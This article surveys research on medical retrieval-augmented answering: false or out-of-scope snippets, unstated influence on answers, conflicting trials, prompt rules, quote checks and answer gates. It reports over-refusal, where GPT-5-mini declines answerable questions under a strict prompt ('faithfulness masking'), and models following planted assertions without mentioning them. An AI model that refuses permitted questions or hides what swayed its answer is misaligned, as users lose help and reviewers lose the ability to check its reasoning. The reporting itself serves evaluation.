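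A small case study of Qwen2.5-7B suggests how this happens. The researchers trained a simple classifier to distinguish treatments from household objects using the numbers that represent each word inside the model. As the model processed the altered evidence, its representation of "toaster" changed, and after about six mentions the classifier consistently labelled it a treatment. Inserting "toaster" into unrelated sentences from trials did not have this effect. The result covers only one word in one small model, but it fits the wider pattern of context overriding what the model had learned.

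Not all of these results are failures. New drugs have names that look made up, so a model should accept a trial of "blirbex". Even for heroin, "higher" can be the faithful answer if it comes with a warning. But a direct request for scepticism produced so few warnings that developers can't rely on it to catch a false snippet.

### Influence that the answer does not mention

Real errors are usually harder to spot than absurd claims. Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026), in *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*, added one plausible sentence to each of 8,627 multiple-choice questions. In one version, the sentence was a fabricated clinical claim that supported a wrong option. In another, it asserted that the wrong option was correct.

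The table shows how often three models chose the wrong option that the sentence supported, and how often their visible responses did not mention the sentence. The researchers measured the second rate on 1,153 of the questions.

| Model | Chose it after false evidence | Chose it after bare assertion | Did not mention evidence | Did not mention assertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 63% | 73% | 10% | 73% |
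| gpt-oss-120b | 43% | 62% | 54% | 93% |
| GPT-5.4 | 21% | 49% | 52% | 87% |

GPT-5.4 resisted the false evidence in most cases, unlike the models that Mo and colleagues tested. Differences between the tasks may explain much of this. A model can answer an exam question from its training and ignore one suspicious sentence, but the answer to a question about what certain trials found depends on those trials. Answering from snippets is more like the second task. All three models chose the right option more than 88% of the time when the added sentence supported it, so they were not simply ignoring the additions.

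A response that doesn't mention the sentence may come from a model that ignored it. To find how often a model followed the sentence without saying so, multiply the share of responses that didn't mention it by the share of those that chose the wrong option. For GPT-5.4 and the bare assertion, this is

0.87 × 0.61 ≈ 53% of all responses

The same calculation gives 64% for the DeepSeek model and 67% for gpt-oss-120b, but only about 1% to 8% for false evidence. This is fairly good news for systems that use snippets, because a model that follows false evidence usually mentions it, so a reader can check it. Bare assertions are more dangerous, and one could reach a model through a patient's record if, for example, a doctor had copied an old misdiagnosis from note to note.

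Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this reasoning mentioned the added sentence far more often than the final response did. Linzmayer and Elhadad used a second model to detect answers swayed by something outside the clinical evidence. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of unswayed answers, it caught 78% of swayed answers from gpt-oss-120b's reasoning, but at most 32% from any model's response alone. The 78% is probably optimistic, since the researchers wrote the second model's guidance using the same data. Developers also can't see the full reasoning of many commercial models, including GPT-5.4, so they have to work from the response.

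A bare assertion made GPT-5.4 choose the wrong option 71 percentage points more often when attributed to an authority, but only 4 points more often when attributed to the patient. Models are right to consider the source, but doing so gives them little protection against a bad journal article, which looks authoritative by default.

### False details in questions and records

A false detail in the question can also lead to errors. In the experiment with made-up terms mentioned in the previous section (Omar, Sorin and colleagues, 2025, *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable to adversarial hallucination attacks*), models elaborated on the false detail in 50% to 82% of cases, depending on the model and the prompt. A cautionary prompt reduced the average from 66% to 44%. Mount Sinai's announcement put the reduction at nearly half, but the average fell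 by only a third. The rate for GPT-4o, the best model tested, fell by more than half, from 53% to 23%. Lowering the temperature did not significantly help.

The same group placed false claims in hospital discharge notes, simulated cases and social media posts in a later study, described by the University of Nebraska Medical Center, and tested 20 models with 3.4 million prompts. Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* describes models repeating false claims from realistic hospital notes. *Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation* reports that appeals to authority made models more likely to accept a claim. Larger models tended to be less susceptible, with exceptions.

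Searching for better papers can't fix a false detail in the question. If a user asks about a syndrome that doesn't exist, the system may retrieve accurate snippets about something similar, and the model may describe the made-up syndrome using those snippets. Checking that the main terms in the question also appear in the snippets would catch some of these cases before the model writes anything.

### Snippets that disagree

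Honest, accurate studies can still have conflicting results. In *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?*, Polzak, Lozano and colleagues (2026) tested how well 25 models handle such conflicts. In a systematic review, researchers gather the studies on a question and weigh them together. The team turned the conclusions of 100 reviews by Cochrane, a non-profit organisation known for such reviews, into 284 questions, and Mo and colleagues took their questions from this set. The models received the studies but not the review, and had to reach the reviewers' conclusion.

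DeepSeek V3 did best, with 62.4%, followed by GPT-4.1 with 60.4%. Newer models have since replaced both. Three clinicians each answered 20 of the questions, taking about ten minutes per question, and averaged 72%. The sample is small, but it suggests the task is hard for people too.

In one published example, the model was asked whether more people survive to leave hospital when untrained bystanders give continuous chest compressions instead of pausing for rescue breaths. None of the three trials had found a significant difference, so the model answered "no difference". But when the Cochrane reviewers pooled the trials, survival was 21% higher with continuous compressions (95% confidence interval 1% to 46%). The model had repeated each trial's result, but a trial with too few patients can miss a real difference that combining trials can reveal.

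The other question was whether starting HIV treatment early raises the risk of a dangerous immune reaction in people with a fungal infection. One study found no significant difference and the other found a higher risk, and the model's answer was "higher". The reviewers were uncertain because there were very few cases and the people who diagnosed them knew which treatment each patient had received.

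Models did worst on questions where the reviewers were uncertain, and often chose a firmer answer. Their accuracy rose with the reviewers' rating of the evidence and with the share of studies that individually supported the reviewers' conclusion. DeepSeek V3 scored 92% when every study did and 41% when none did. This gap is partly circular because DeepSeek V3 also judged what each study supported. If it misread the only study for a question, that question would count both as having no supporting studies and as a wrong answer. The link between accuracy and the reviewers' own ratings does not have this problem.

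Polzak and colleagues then asked the models to summarise each study's design and patients and grade its evidence before answering. Accuracy still depended on the quality of the evidence, and DeepSeek V3's overall accuracy fell by nearly 20%. So it seems unwise to leave a model to weigh conflicting trials. The snippets should include the conclusion of a good systematic review if one exists, and otherwise the answer should report the disagreement.

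### Finding the snippet behind a bad answer

Some bad snippets will get through vetting. When the model gives a wrong answer, developers can often find the snippet responsible by removing snippets and asking the question again.

| Test | Result | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Remove all the snippets | The error remains | The model can produce the error from its training |
| Remove one snippet | The error disappears | That snippet contributes, perhaps together with others |
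| Remove each snippet in turn | The error always remains | Several snippets can each cause it, or it comes from training |
| Supply one snippet alone | The error appears, but not without any snippets | That snippet is enough to cause it |

With five snippets, removing each in turn takes only five extra runs, so this is a sensible place to start. It fails when two snippets contain the same mistake, because removing one leaves the other in place. Testing each snippet alone can catch a repeated mistake, but it misses errors that occur only when two snippets are used together.

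Rorseth and colleagues deal with both problems by testing combinations of snippets. They look for rules of the form "whenever these snippets are present, the answer is wrong". In their example, a medical chatbot retrieves five documents and wrongly plays down the benefits of pulmonary rehabilitation, a programme of exercise and education, for long COVID. The answer is wrong whenever documents 2 and 4 are both present, but neither is enough by itself. To establish this rule, the program has to confirm that the answer is wrong for all eight combinations that include both documents. An expert can then review the pair.

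The number of combinations doubles with every added snippet, from 32 for five snippets to 1,024 for ten. The program saves time by starting with all the snippets and working down. If the answer is right for some combination, no smaller set within it can be a rule, so the program skips those sets. In tests on general-knowledge questions, finding every rule of this kind among ten sources took about 500 model calls. Beyond ten, the researchers suggest testing sources in groups and splitting only the groups that matter. In their example, finding the two sources that matter among 50 takes at most 78 calls, but this method works only when few sources matter.

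Each run also requires a judgment of whether the answer is wrong. In the long COVID case, a second model compares each answer with authoritative evidence that the user supplies. The method therefore finds the cause of a known error but cannot discover errors on its own.

Removing snippets can give misleading results when a model answers from memory. Rorseth and colleagues told GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 to return "N/A" if the sources were insufficient. The models often guessed instead, and many guesses were right, probably because the questions came from Wikipedia, which the models may have seen in training. So if an answer stays right after a snippet is removed, the model may not have used the remaining snippets at all.

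### What to settle before the model sees a snippet

Developers can do much of this selection and vetting in advance with filters and labels. PubMed searches can be filtered by publication date and study type, so a program can apply both filters without assessing the medical content.

The snippets should exclude any guideline edition that a newer one has replaced. Research papers are harder to filter by date, because a small new trial shouldn't automatically displace a large older review. Keeping both is safer, with the date attached to each snippet so that the answer can include it.

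Study type gives a rough ranking of evidence. Systematic reviews of randomised trials come first, then single randomised trials, then studies that observe patients without assigning treatments, then case reports and expert opinion. But a randomised trial can still be weak, as the question about HIV treatment shows. Cochrane's reviewers often rate how certain they are of each result, and developers should keep that rating in the snippet, because a model can't faithfully report that evidence is of low certainty without it.

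The patients in the snippet also need to match the patient in the question. The trial in the worked example enrolled adults aged 65 or over, so it is weak evidence for a 50-year-old. If the system finds no better snippet, it can still supply this one, but the model should either state the mismatch in its answer or abstain.

The amount of text included around the key sentence matters just as much. In the worked example, the result and the exclusion of people with severe kidney disease are in the same sentence. Many papers put them in separate paragraphs, and a system that retrieves only the sentence with the result will miss the exclusion. An answer that applies the result to someone with severe kidney disease could then pass every later check.

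Polzak and colleagues found that accuracy generally fell as the input grew. Weaker models often did better with abstracts alone, while the best ones usually did better with full articles. Mo and colleagues found that models accepted false evidence about as readily from full articles as from abstracts. A reasonable default, though none of these studies tested it, is to supply the whole abstract and add the paper's eligibility criteria whenever the question concerns a particular patient.

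## Writing rules into the instructions

After choosing the snippets, developers usually tell the model how to use them. Common rules are to use only the snippets, keep their hedges and the populations they describe, cite a source for each claim, and abstain if the snippets don't contain the answer. These rules change what models write, but they can also make a model decline questions it could answer from the snippets, or even answer more of them incorrectly.

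### The usual rules and what they are for

The instruction "Use only the snippets" is meant to prevent invented facts and unsupported additions. Some developers use a softer version. In *When Retrieval Helps and Distracts*, Deka and Singh (2026) asked models to judge health claims using PubMed abstracts, and told them to prioritize the abstracts over prior knowledge when the abstracts were sufficient. This wording lets a model fill gaps in the abstracts with knowledge from its training.

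The strict version leaves it unclear whether the model may draw conclusions. A model that follows it literally might not calculate from "4 of 206" that about 2% of the people on drug X had strokes. The instruction should allow simple arithmetic and conclusions that follow from the snippets.

The rule "Keep hedges and populations" is meant to prevent answers that sound broader or more certain than the evidence. The rule should name the details to keep, because in Peters and Chin-Yee's study, a general request for accuracy made most models' summaries broader.

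Telling the model to cite each claim gives readers something to check. It may also discourage the model from writing claims that no snippet supports, though the model can still attach a citation to an unsupported claim. The citation should come straight after the claim. If it comes at the end of a paragraph with three claims, readers can't tell which of them it supports.

An instruction to abstain when the snippets don't address the question is meant to stop the model from filling gaps. It works only if the rest of the prompt lets the model abstain. *A hybrid RAG and rule-based reasoning framework for technical document analysis* (Thomas, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that turns documents such as hospital discharge policies into rules for a program to apply. One of its prompts asked a model which stored statements matched a user's question, and required at least one.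 When none matched, the model chose one anyway. The team fixed this by allowing an empty list.

Medical questions often have several parts, so the model also needs permission to abstain on one part and answer the others. An instruction for the worked example might read:

> Answer the question from the numbered snippets below.
>
> 1. Use only facts in the snippets. You may do simple arithmetic and draw conclusions that follow from them.
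> 2. When you report a result, keep the snippet's hedges (such as "may"), patient group, dose, comparator and time span. Mention any exclusion that affects the question.
> 3. After each claim, give the number of the snippet that supports it.
> 4. If the snippets do not answer part of the question, say so and answer the rest. If snippets disagree, report both results.

If the question covers both stroke and kidney disease, a model that follows these rules will report the stroke result and then write something like "The snippets do not show whether drug X is safe in kidney disease. The trial excluded people with severe kidney disease (snippet 1)." This is more useful than a bare refusal because it explains why the evidence is missing.

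### MisleadQA: the same instruction with good and bad evidence

In *MISLEADQA*, Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026) tested an instruction that resembles rules 1 and 4. They used 959 non-medical multiple-choice questions, 400 about minimum wages in US states and the rest about general knowledge, such as who was prime minister of India on a certain date. Each question has one correct answer, three wrong ones and the option "Insufficient information", which counts as abstaining.

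The researchers wrote three short passages for each question. One question asks for Nebraska's minimum wage on 1 January 1997.

| Passage | Content | Answer it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | The wage on 1 January 1997 was $4.25 | $4.25 (right) |
| Out of scope | The wage on 1 January 1998 was $5.15 | $5.15 (wrong) |
| False | The wage on 1 January 1997 was $5.15 | $5.15 (wrong) |

The out-of-scope passage is true but describes the wrong year. A medical equivalent is an accurate snippet about patients other than the one in the question.

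Six open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters (a measure of size) answered the questions: three sizes of Qwen3, plus Llama 3.1, Gemma 3 and OLMo 2. They first received the passages with no advice on using them. They then received the same passages with a "context-faithful" instruction, which told them to

- use only evidence about "the exact entity, time, population, and conditions asked about";
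- ignore evidence about anything else;
- not correct the evidence from outside knowledge;
- abstain if the applicable evidence was insufficient or in conflict.

The table shows the average results without and with the instruction. The "suggested wrong answer" is the one given in the out-of-scope and false passages. The remaining responses gave one of the other two wrong answers.

| Passages supplied | Correct | Suggested wrong answer | Abstained |
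|---|---|---|---|
| Correct only | 99% → 91% | 1% → 3% | 0% → 1% |
| Out of scope only | 57% → 7% | 29% → 15% | 12% → 78% |
| False only | 18% → 14% | 75% → 69% | 6% → 13% |
| Correct and out of scope | 99% → 94% | 1% → 2% | 0% → 2% |
| Correct and false | 77% → 42% | 21% → 13% | 2% → 44% |

Except where a model was given the correct passage alone, the figures cover only questions it had already answered correctly without any passages, about half of the total.

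The instruction worked best when the only evidence was out of scope. Models chose the wrong answer half as often, and this average understates the effect because OLMo 2's rate barely changed (73% before, 63% after). For the other five models, the rate fell from 21% to 6%. Correct answers also fell, from 57% to 7%, but these had come from the models' memory, and abstaining was the right response because the instruction was to use only the evidence.

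The false passage had about as much influence with the instruction as without it. This is what the instruction requires, since it forbids the model to correct the evidence.

When the correct and false passages appeared together, the models were supposed to notice the conflict and abstain. They abstained in 44% of cases on average, with rates ranging from 7% for the largest Qwen3 model to 99% for Gemma 3. The order of the passages also mattered. Without the instruction, the models chose the wrong answer 38% of the time when the false passage came first and 4% when the correct passage came first. The first passage was also closest to the question, so either being first or being close to the question could explain the difference.

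The fall from 99% to 91% with good evidence is the most worrying result, because the models had everything they needed to answer correctly. They rarely abstained, so they answered wrongly in nearly all the lost cases. Most of the drop came from Qwen3-8B, which scored 78%, and Qwen3-14B, which scored 81%. The other four models scored between 93% and 99%.

The published counts also imply that the losses fell mostly on questions the model could not answer from memory. With the instruction and the correct passage, Qwen3-8B was right on 95% of the 387 questions it could also answer from memory, but on only about 66% of the other 572. For Qwen3-14B, the figures are 96% and about 68%. In medicine, the questions that need the passage would include those about trials published after the model's training. Wang and colleagues don't explain the errors, but they turned off Qwen3's reasoning mode and accepted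 only a single letter as an answer, so models that can reason first may do better.

Whether the instruction is worth using depends on how often the search fails. With only out-of-scope evidence, it cut wrong answers of all kinds by about 16 percentage points. With good evidence, it added about 7. If *p* is the share of questions with only out-of-scope evidence, the two effects cancel when

16*p* = 7(1 − *p*), which gives *p* ≈ 30%

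Below that share, the instruction would produce more wrong answers overall. If answers from memory also count as errors, as they do under a strict standard of faithfulness, the break-even point falls to about 10%. These figures are rough because the two results come from different sets of questions. A model that does no worse on good evidence when given the instruction has no such trade-off.

The experiment can't separate the effects of the individual rules, because the models received either all of them or none. The rise in abstention might come from the permission to abstain, the ban on outside knowledge or the demand for an exact match. The errors the models made when the evidence was good might come from one of the rules or from the longer prompt. To find out, researchers would have to remove one rule at a time and repeat the test.

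A separate test suggests why models have trouble following rules about scope. When the researchers asked the models directly whether an out-of-scope passage applied to the question, they correctly answered no only 62% of the time. Even on questions where a model had answered this correctly, it chose the passage's wrong answer 20% of the time when answering without the instruction. Being able to identify a passage as out of scope is evidently not enough to make a model ignore it, so it seems safer to remove such passages before the model answers.

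### Looking faithful by refusing

A model can also get a high faithfulness score by refusing too often. In *Not All Needles Are Found*, Ebrahimzadeh and Salili (2026) inserted made-up facts into Honoré de Balzac's fiction and asked four models about them. Some questions had answers stated in the text, some required an inference, and some had no answer in the text. Their "faithfulness" score measures how well a model recognised the unanswerable questions.

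The plain prompt asked for the most logical answer that the text supported. The stricter prompt also told the model to reply "Not mentioned in the text or story" if the information was missing, prohibited any inference beyond the text, and ended with "Don't make it up." The table shows the scores under both prompts when each model received the longest text it could accept. Newer models have since replaced all four.

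| Model | Stated facts | Inferences | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99% → 97% | 98% → 99% | 86% → 86% |
| GPT-5-mini | 89% → 72% | 88% → 68% | 73% → 90% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68% → 67% | 48% → 48% | 78% → 77% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 99% → 97% | 92% → 94% | 84% → 87% |

With the stricter prompt, GPT-5-mini started to decline questions that the text answered, so the last column alone makes its improvement look greater than it was. Ebrahimzadeh and Salili call this "faithfulness masking" and point out that a model that refused every question would score 100%. Some of the improvement may still be real, because the plain prompt didn't include the option of saying that the answer was missing.

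The other three models lost at most two points on any measure, so a strict instruction does not always cause over-refusal. Averaged over all lengths, GPT-5-mini's score on stated facts fell only from 96% to 90%, but its failures were concentrated in texts longer than about 160,000 tokens (word fragments). A system that supplies whole patient records is therefore more exposed to this problem than one that supplies ten snippets.

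### Adding a check that doesn't rely on the instruction

Hintsanen (2026), in *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, compared an instruction to abstain with a program that blocks doubtful answers. The program, called a gate, scores each answer on three measures from 0 to 1:

- *A*, how far three separate answers to the question agree;
- *P*, how similar the answer remains when the question is reworded;
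- *C*, the share of the answer's main words that also occur in the evidence.

It then computes

support deficit = 1 − (*A* + *P* + *C*) ÷ 3

and blocks the answer if the result is above 0.55. The test used 50 handmade questions, ten in each of five groups. One group was answerable. In the others, the evidence was missing, contradictory or on the right topic but without the answer, or the prompt demanded a confident reply to an unanswerable question. The three models, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o, are all several generations old.

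| Method | Answered when it should have abstained: GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 38% | 30% | 50% |
| Instruction | 0% | 0% | 6% |
| Gate | 20% | 18% | 24% |
| Both | 0% | 0% | 4% |

The percentages are shares of all 50 questions, and for GPT-3.5 Turbo they include a wrong answer to an answerable question. With the instruction, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o each refused one of the ten answerable questions. The gate blocked none of these, but it let the same two models answer seven of the ten questions with contradictory evidence. The reason is easy to see from the formula. A model that always picks the same side of a disagreement gives consistent answers, and their words occur in the evidence. With the lowest values that Hintsanen reports for these answers, the score is

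1 − (0.67 + 0.46 + 0.26) ÷ 3 ≈ 0.54

which is just under the limit. A gate like this measures whether an answer is stable, and a model can be stably wrong.

Hintsanen argues for combining the two methods, but for GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o the combination did no better than the instruction alone, and it required about 22 model calls per question. It helped GPT-3.5 Turbo on one question. The gate's benefit was clearer in a second test of 100 questions with no evidence. The instruction made GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini abstain every time, but GPT-3.5 Turbo abstained only 62 times until the gate was used, when it abstained on all 100. So an external check is most useful for a model that follows instructions poorly.

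### Logical rules as extra input

Some earlier systems used the prompt for a different kind of rule, which describes how facts in the world are connected. In *RuleRAG*, an example is that a company's share price rises after it merges with an influential company. Chen and colleagues took such rules from knowledge graphs and chose among them automatically:

1. A program compares the question with every rule and keeps the most similar ones, provided that they pass a minimum score.
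2. It adds each of these rules to the question in turn and searches for documents, so that the search can find evidence that is logically related but worded differently.
3. It puts the question, the rules and all the retrieved documents into the prompt, and tells the model to reason with the rules.

The researchers tested this on five sets of general questions that they had built from the same knowledge graphs. With Llama 2 7B, an early open model, an average of 6.7% of answers were exactly correct with ordinary retrieval, 9.0% when the rules guided the search, and 12.6% when the rules were also included in the prompt. On four existing question sets, which the researchers had not designed around rules, the gains were 0.2 to 1.4 percentage points. Training the search component and the model to use rules helped far more than the prompt did, raising the average on the first five sets to 36.7%.

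Zafar, Mishra and Ekbal (2024), in *MedLogic-AQA*, applied a similar idea to medicine, but used the same six rules for every question. One of them is

treats(X, Y) and is_a(Y, Z) ⇒ treats(X, Z)

One rule is that if X treats Y, and Y is a type of Z, then X treats Z. A program finds the medical terms in the context, looks up their relations in a large medical vocabulary, and keeps the triples (two terms and the relation between them) that fit the rules. The researchers then trained Llama 2 in two stages, first to produce these triples from the question, context, answer and rules, and then to write the answer from the question, context and rules.

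They tested the result on BioASQ questions, scoring how well the entities in each answer matched those in the expert's answer (100 is a perfect match). A Llama 2 model trained without the rules scored 24.9. Adding the rules to its input barely helped, raising the score to 25.1, while the two-stage training reached 38.5. The larger gain could come from learning the rules or simply from the additional training, and the comparison can't separate the two.

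Human raters saw more benefit. They scored answers from 1 to 5 for consistency with the context, and the average rose from 3.25 to 3.65 with the rules in the input and to 4.14 with two-stage training. But the raters were linguists and may have missed medical errors.

Several of the rules are also invalid. By the rule above, antibiotics treat pneumonia because they treat bacterial pneumonia, which is a type of pneumonia, but they don't treat viral pneumonia. The rule turns a finding about one group into a claim about a wider one, which is the error that an instruction to keep populations should prevent. Another rule produced the triple "tamoxifen diagnoses temozolomide", although both are cancer drugs.

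Even a valid rule of this kind is poorly suited to producing faithful answers, because the snippets don't entail a conclusion that depends on a rule none of them contains. Such rules are better suited to searching, where a bad rule only retrieves an irrelevant document that later steps can still filter out.

### When the model copies the prompt

Developers often include an example in the prompt to show the model what a good answer looks like, but the model can copy that example into its answer. Thomas and colleagues used a small model to extract rules from documents, and it returned a real example from their prompt as if it came from the document. They replaced the example with an obviously invented one.

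An invented example in the prompt makes copying easy to detect, though it doesn't prevent it. If the example is about "drug X", a program can search every answer for that name. If the example is about a real drug, a copied claim might look plausible and even be true. Any program that compares answers with the evidence should leave the prompt's example out of that evidence, or it will treat copied text as supported.

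Models can also copy a template. Deka and Singh asked models for a verdict, a passage of evidence and an explanation, each in its own field. Some outputs repeated template text in the evidence field instead of describing evidence about the claim. The researchers excluded runs with this fault from their scores but kept a record of them. Checking only that the field was not empty would have missed the fault.

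Examples can also mislead a model. One of Deka and Singh's examples uses the claim that French lay people and health professionals "uniformly agree" about when a doctor may breach confidentiality. The reasoning in the example is that they disagree substantially, but the verdict is "unaddressed" instead of "contradicted". A model that imitates this example may label other contradicted claims "unaddressed".

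The examples did not reliably help either. Ten models judged claims without retrieved abstracts, using similar prompts with and without examples, and six scored lower on verdicts with the examples. Developers should therefore test a prompt without examples before assuming it needs them.

### When an instruction is enough

An instruction may be enough if the model follows it reliably in tests, a reader will check the answer, and an occasional failure would do little harm. A tool that helps a researcher sort through papers could meet these conditions. The tests should include questions that the snippets answer, questions that they don't, and questions with snippets about the wrong patients. Testers should count correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately, as Wang and colleagues recommend, since a model may give fewer wrong answers only by abstaining more often.

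In Hintsanen's two tests, GPT-4o with the instruction abstained in all 140 cases where it should have, but it could still sometimes give unsupported answers. When an error doesn't occur in *n* trials, its true rate could be as high as about 3 ÷ *n* (with 95% confidence), which here is about 2%. Real questions are also more varied than test questions, which adds to the uncertainty.

A rule needs enforcement when one failure could change a patient's treatment, or when the model often breaks it. Enforcement is also worthwhile whenever software can do it easily and exactly, for example by checking that an answer includes citations.

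Rules about hedges and populations are harder to enforce because they depend on meaning. One of Thomas and colleagues' source sentences said that a patient should not be cleared for discharge without a specialist review. The model extracted a correct rule from it, but also a second rule to clear the patient for discharge. The system's safeguard can't detect a reversal like this because it compares words, and the words are the same. These rules are still worth including in the instructions, but the answer also needs a check that compares its meaning with the snippet's.

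## Requiring the model to copy from the source

Comparing words is much easier than comparing meanings. If a model has to copy its evidence from the snippets, a short program can confirm that the copied words appear there. The table lists four ways to use this check, from loosest to strictest.

| Method | Who writes the answer | What software can guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| A quotation beside each claim | The model, in its own words | Each quotation occurs in the source |
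| Training that rewards copying | The model, mostly in the source's words | Nothing, unless a separate check follows |
| A template filled with source sentences | The model writes the framing, and a program inserts the sentences | The inserted sentences are unchanged |
| Output limited to a knowledge graph | The model, choosing among permitted facts | Each fact in the restricted part is in the graph |

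None of these guarantees covers whether the copied text supports the answer, and most of the failures in recent experiments are of this kind.

### Checking a quotation

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, had models follow each claim with a marker that names a section of a guideline and gives a short quotation from it. A program then looks for the quotation in that section, in up to three steps:

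1. **Exact match.** The quotation occurs in the section character for character.
2. **Match after normalisation.** The program puts both texts into a standard form and looks again. It changes capitals to lower case, makes all dashes and quotation marks alike, reduces runs of spaces to one, and removes bullets, table markup and the guideline's own reference numbers.
3. **Match with an ellipsis.** If the quotation has an ellipsis in the middle, the program splits it there and checks that the pieces occur in the section in the same order. It ignores pieces shorter than ten characters, and at least two longer ones must remain.

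Here is how the check would treat four quotations from the fictitious trial of drug X.

| Quotation | Result |
|---|---|
| "may have reduced stroke compared with warfarin" | Exact match |
| "Drug X 5 mg twice daily may have reduced stroke" | Match after normalisation (the source has a small "d") |
| "drug X 5 mg twice daily … reduced stroke compared with warfarin" | Match with an ellipsis |
| "drug X 5 mg once daily" | No match |

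The third quotation passes even though its ellipsis omits "may have". The rule about short pieces allows a worse error. "In a randomised trial … 50 mg … may have reduced stroke" would also pass, because the false dose is too short for the program to check. Developers could drop the ellipsis step with little effect, since ellipses accounted for at most 2.1% of the quotations from 13 of the 14 models tested. Normalisation is more useful. Without it, 24% of the quotations from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, would have failed.

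Software can also do the copying instead of the model. Yeung's *Deterministic Quoting* describes a design in which the model only chooses a passage and a database lookup supplies the text, so the model cannot alter it. Willison (2024) points out that the model can still pick a misleading passage or add invented details in the text around the quotation. Lopes, Conceição and colleagues (2025) used a similar method in *lasigeBioTM* to correct copying errors. Their small model, Mistral 7B, often failed to copy snippets word for word but usually got the beginning and end right, so a program found those two points in the document and returned everything between them.

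### Fourteen models and four guidelines

Zhang and colleagues used their check to measure how well 14 models back up their answers. The sources were four American guidelines on heart disease prevention, high blood pressure, cholesterol and diabetes. GPT-4o-mini wrote 222 questions, three from each of 74 subsections. One of the three asked for a fact, one described a patient, and one asked how to discuss the matter with a patient. Two clinical professionals had reviewed an earlier set of 135 questions made with the same prompts. One approved them all, and the other suggested new wording for five.

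DeepSeek V4 Flash selected guideline sections for each question, and every model received the same selection. It included the subsection behind the question about 92% of the time. The models had to answer in two or three short sentences, using only these sections, with a quotation after each claim. The researchers then applied four filters in turn:

1. Keep each sentence that contains at least one checkable clinical claim.
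2. Of these, keep the ones with a citation. A citation counts only for the nearest claim before it.
3. Keep the ones with at least one quotation that passes the check.
4. Keep the ones that their quotations fully support. DeepSeek V4 Flash judged this from the question, the sentence and the quotations alone.

A claim in this study is therefore a whole sentence, and it fails if any detail is unsupported. The table shows the share of each model's claims that passed the second, third and fourth filters. The last column also counts claims for which a later search found the missing evidence.

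| Model | Claims | Cited | Quotation matches | Fully supported | After search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 568 | 100.0% | 99.1% | 78.3% | 92.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 536 | 99.8% | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 612 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 73.5% | 92.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 535 | 98.5% | 97.6% | 72.0% | 92.3% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 581 | 100.0% | 99.8% | 66.8% | 90.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 433 | 100.0% | 96.5% | 60.3% | 92.6% |
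| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 522 | 98.5% | 97.9% | 59.2% | 91.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 658 | 98.0% | 98.0% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 657 | 95.0% | 94.5% | 36.4% | 86.0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 724 | 92.1% | 90.2% | 36.3% | 81.6% |
| Kimi K3 | 661 | 98.5% | 97.9% | 33.1% | 88.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 345 | 74.8% | 56.5% | 24.9% | 38.6% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 631 | 66.1% | 55.2% | 21.1% | 43.3% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 570 | 49.6% | 36.3% | 13.2% | 29.3% |

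Even the best model, GPT-5-mini, did not fully support more than a fifth of its claims. Newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.4, have since replaced several of those tested.

The three lowest-scoring models had trouble citing and copying. GPT-4.1-mini tended to put all its citations at the end of the answer, and nearly a third of Claude Haiku 4.5's quotations did not match the source. Claude Opus 5 copied almost perfectly, but its quotations fully supported only 37.1% of its claims. It scored 43.4% and 43.2% in two repeat runs, so 37.1% is the lowest of its three results. GPT-5-mini scored between 78.3% and 81.8%.

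### What the quotations left out

Across all 14 models, 7,049 claims had a matching quotation. Only two of these claims contradicted their quotation, but 3,145 lacked its full support in one of four ways.

| Error | All models | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported addition: a detail missing from the quotation | 2,725 | 347 | 88 |
| Inflated strength: "may consider" becomes "should" | 293 | 40 | 18 |
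| Inflated scope: advice for one group becomes advice for a wider one | 115 | 9 | 11 |
| Inflated causation: an association becomes a cause | 12 | 5 | 1 |

In a typical addition, one of Claude Opus 5's answers recommends counselling a woman about low-dose aspirin to prevent pre-eclampsia, a dangerous pregnancy condition involving high blood pressure.

| Detail in the claim | In the quotation? |
|---|---|
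| She should be counselled about low-dose aspirin | Yes |
| The dose is 81 mg daily | Yes |
| The purpose is to reduce the risk of pre-eclampsia | Yes |
| She should start from 12 weeks' gestation | No |

The claim is therefore only partially supported, and a clinician who wants to confirm the starting date has to open the guideline. The quotation also starts mid-sentence, at "should be counseled", so it doesn't show which patients the advice is for. The judge's instructions are not to penalise a claim for this if the question already describes the patient. That makes sense for grading the claim, but a reader still can't confirm from the quotation that the advice applies to the patient.

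To find out whether such details came from the guidelines, the researchers gave DeepSeek V4 Flash each partially supported claim with an addition, along with everything the original model had read. It had to copy out passages that supported the whole claim, and a program confirmed that the passages were genuine. For Claude Opus 5, the search succeeded for 316 of 345 claims. Adding these to the 244 that already had full support gives

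(244 + 316) ÷ 658 = 85.1%

Across all the models, the search succeeded 94% of the time. Most of these additions were apparently faithful to the guidelines, and the fault was in the quotations. However, Zhang and colleagues do not report having people check whether the new passages supported the claims.

According to the published counts, Claude Opus 5 overstated 54 of its other 98 claims in strength, scope or causation. Another 29 contained additions for which the search found no evidence, 13 had no matching quotation, and two had quotations that did not support them at all. Overstatement was therefore more common than invention, but the search did not cover overstated claims, so another passage might justify the stronger wording in some of them.

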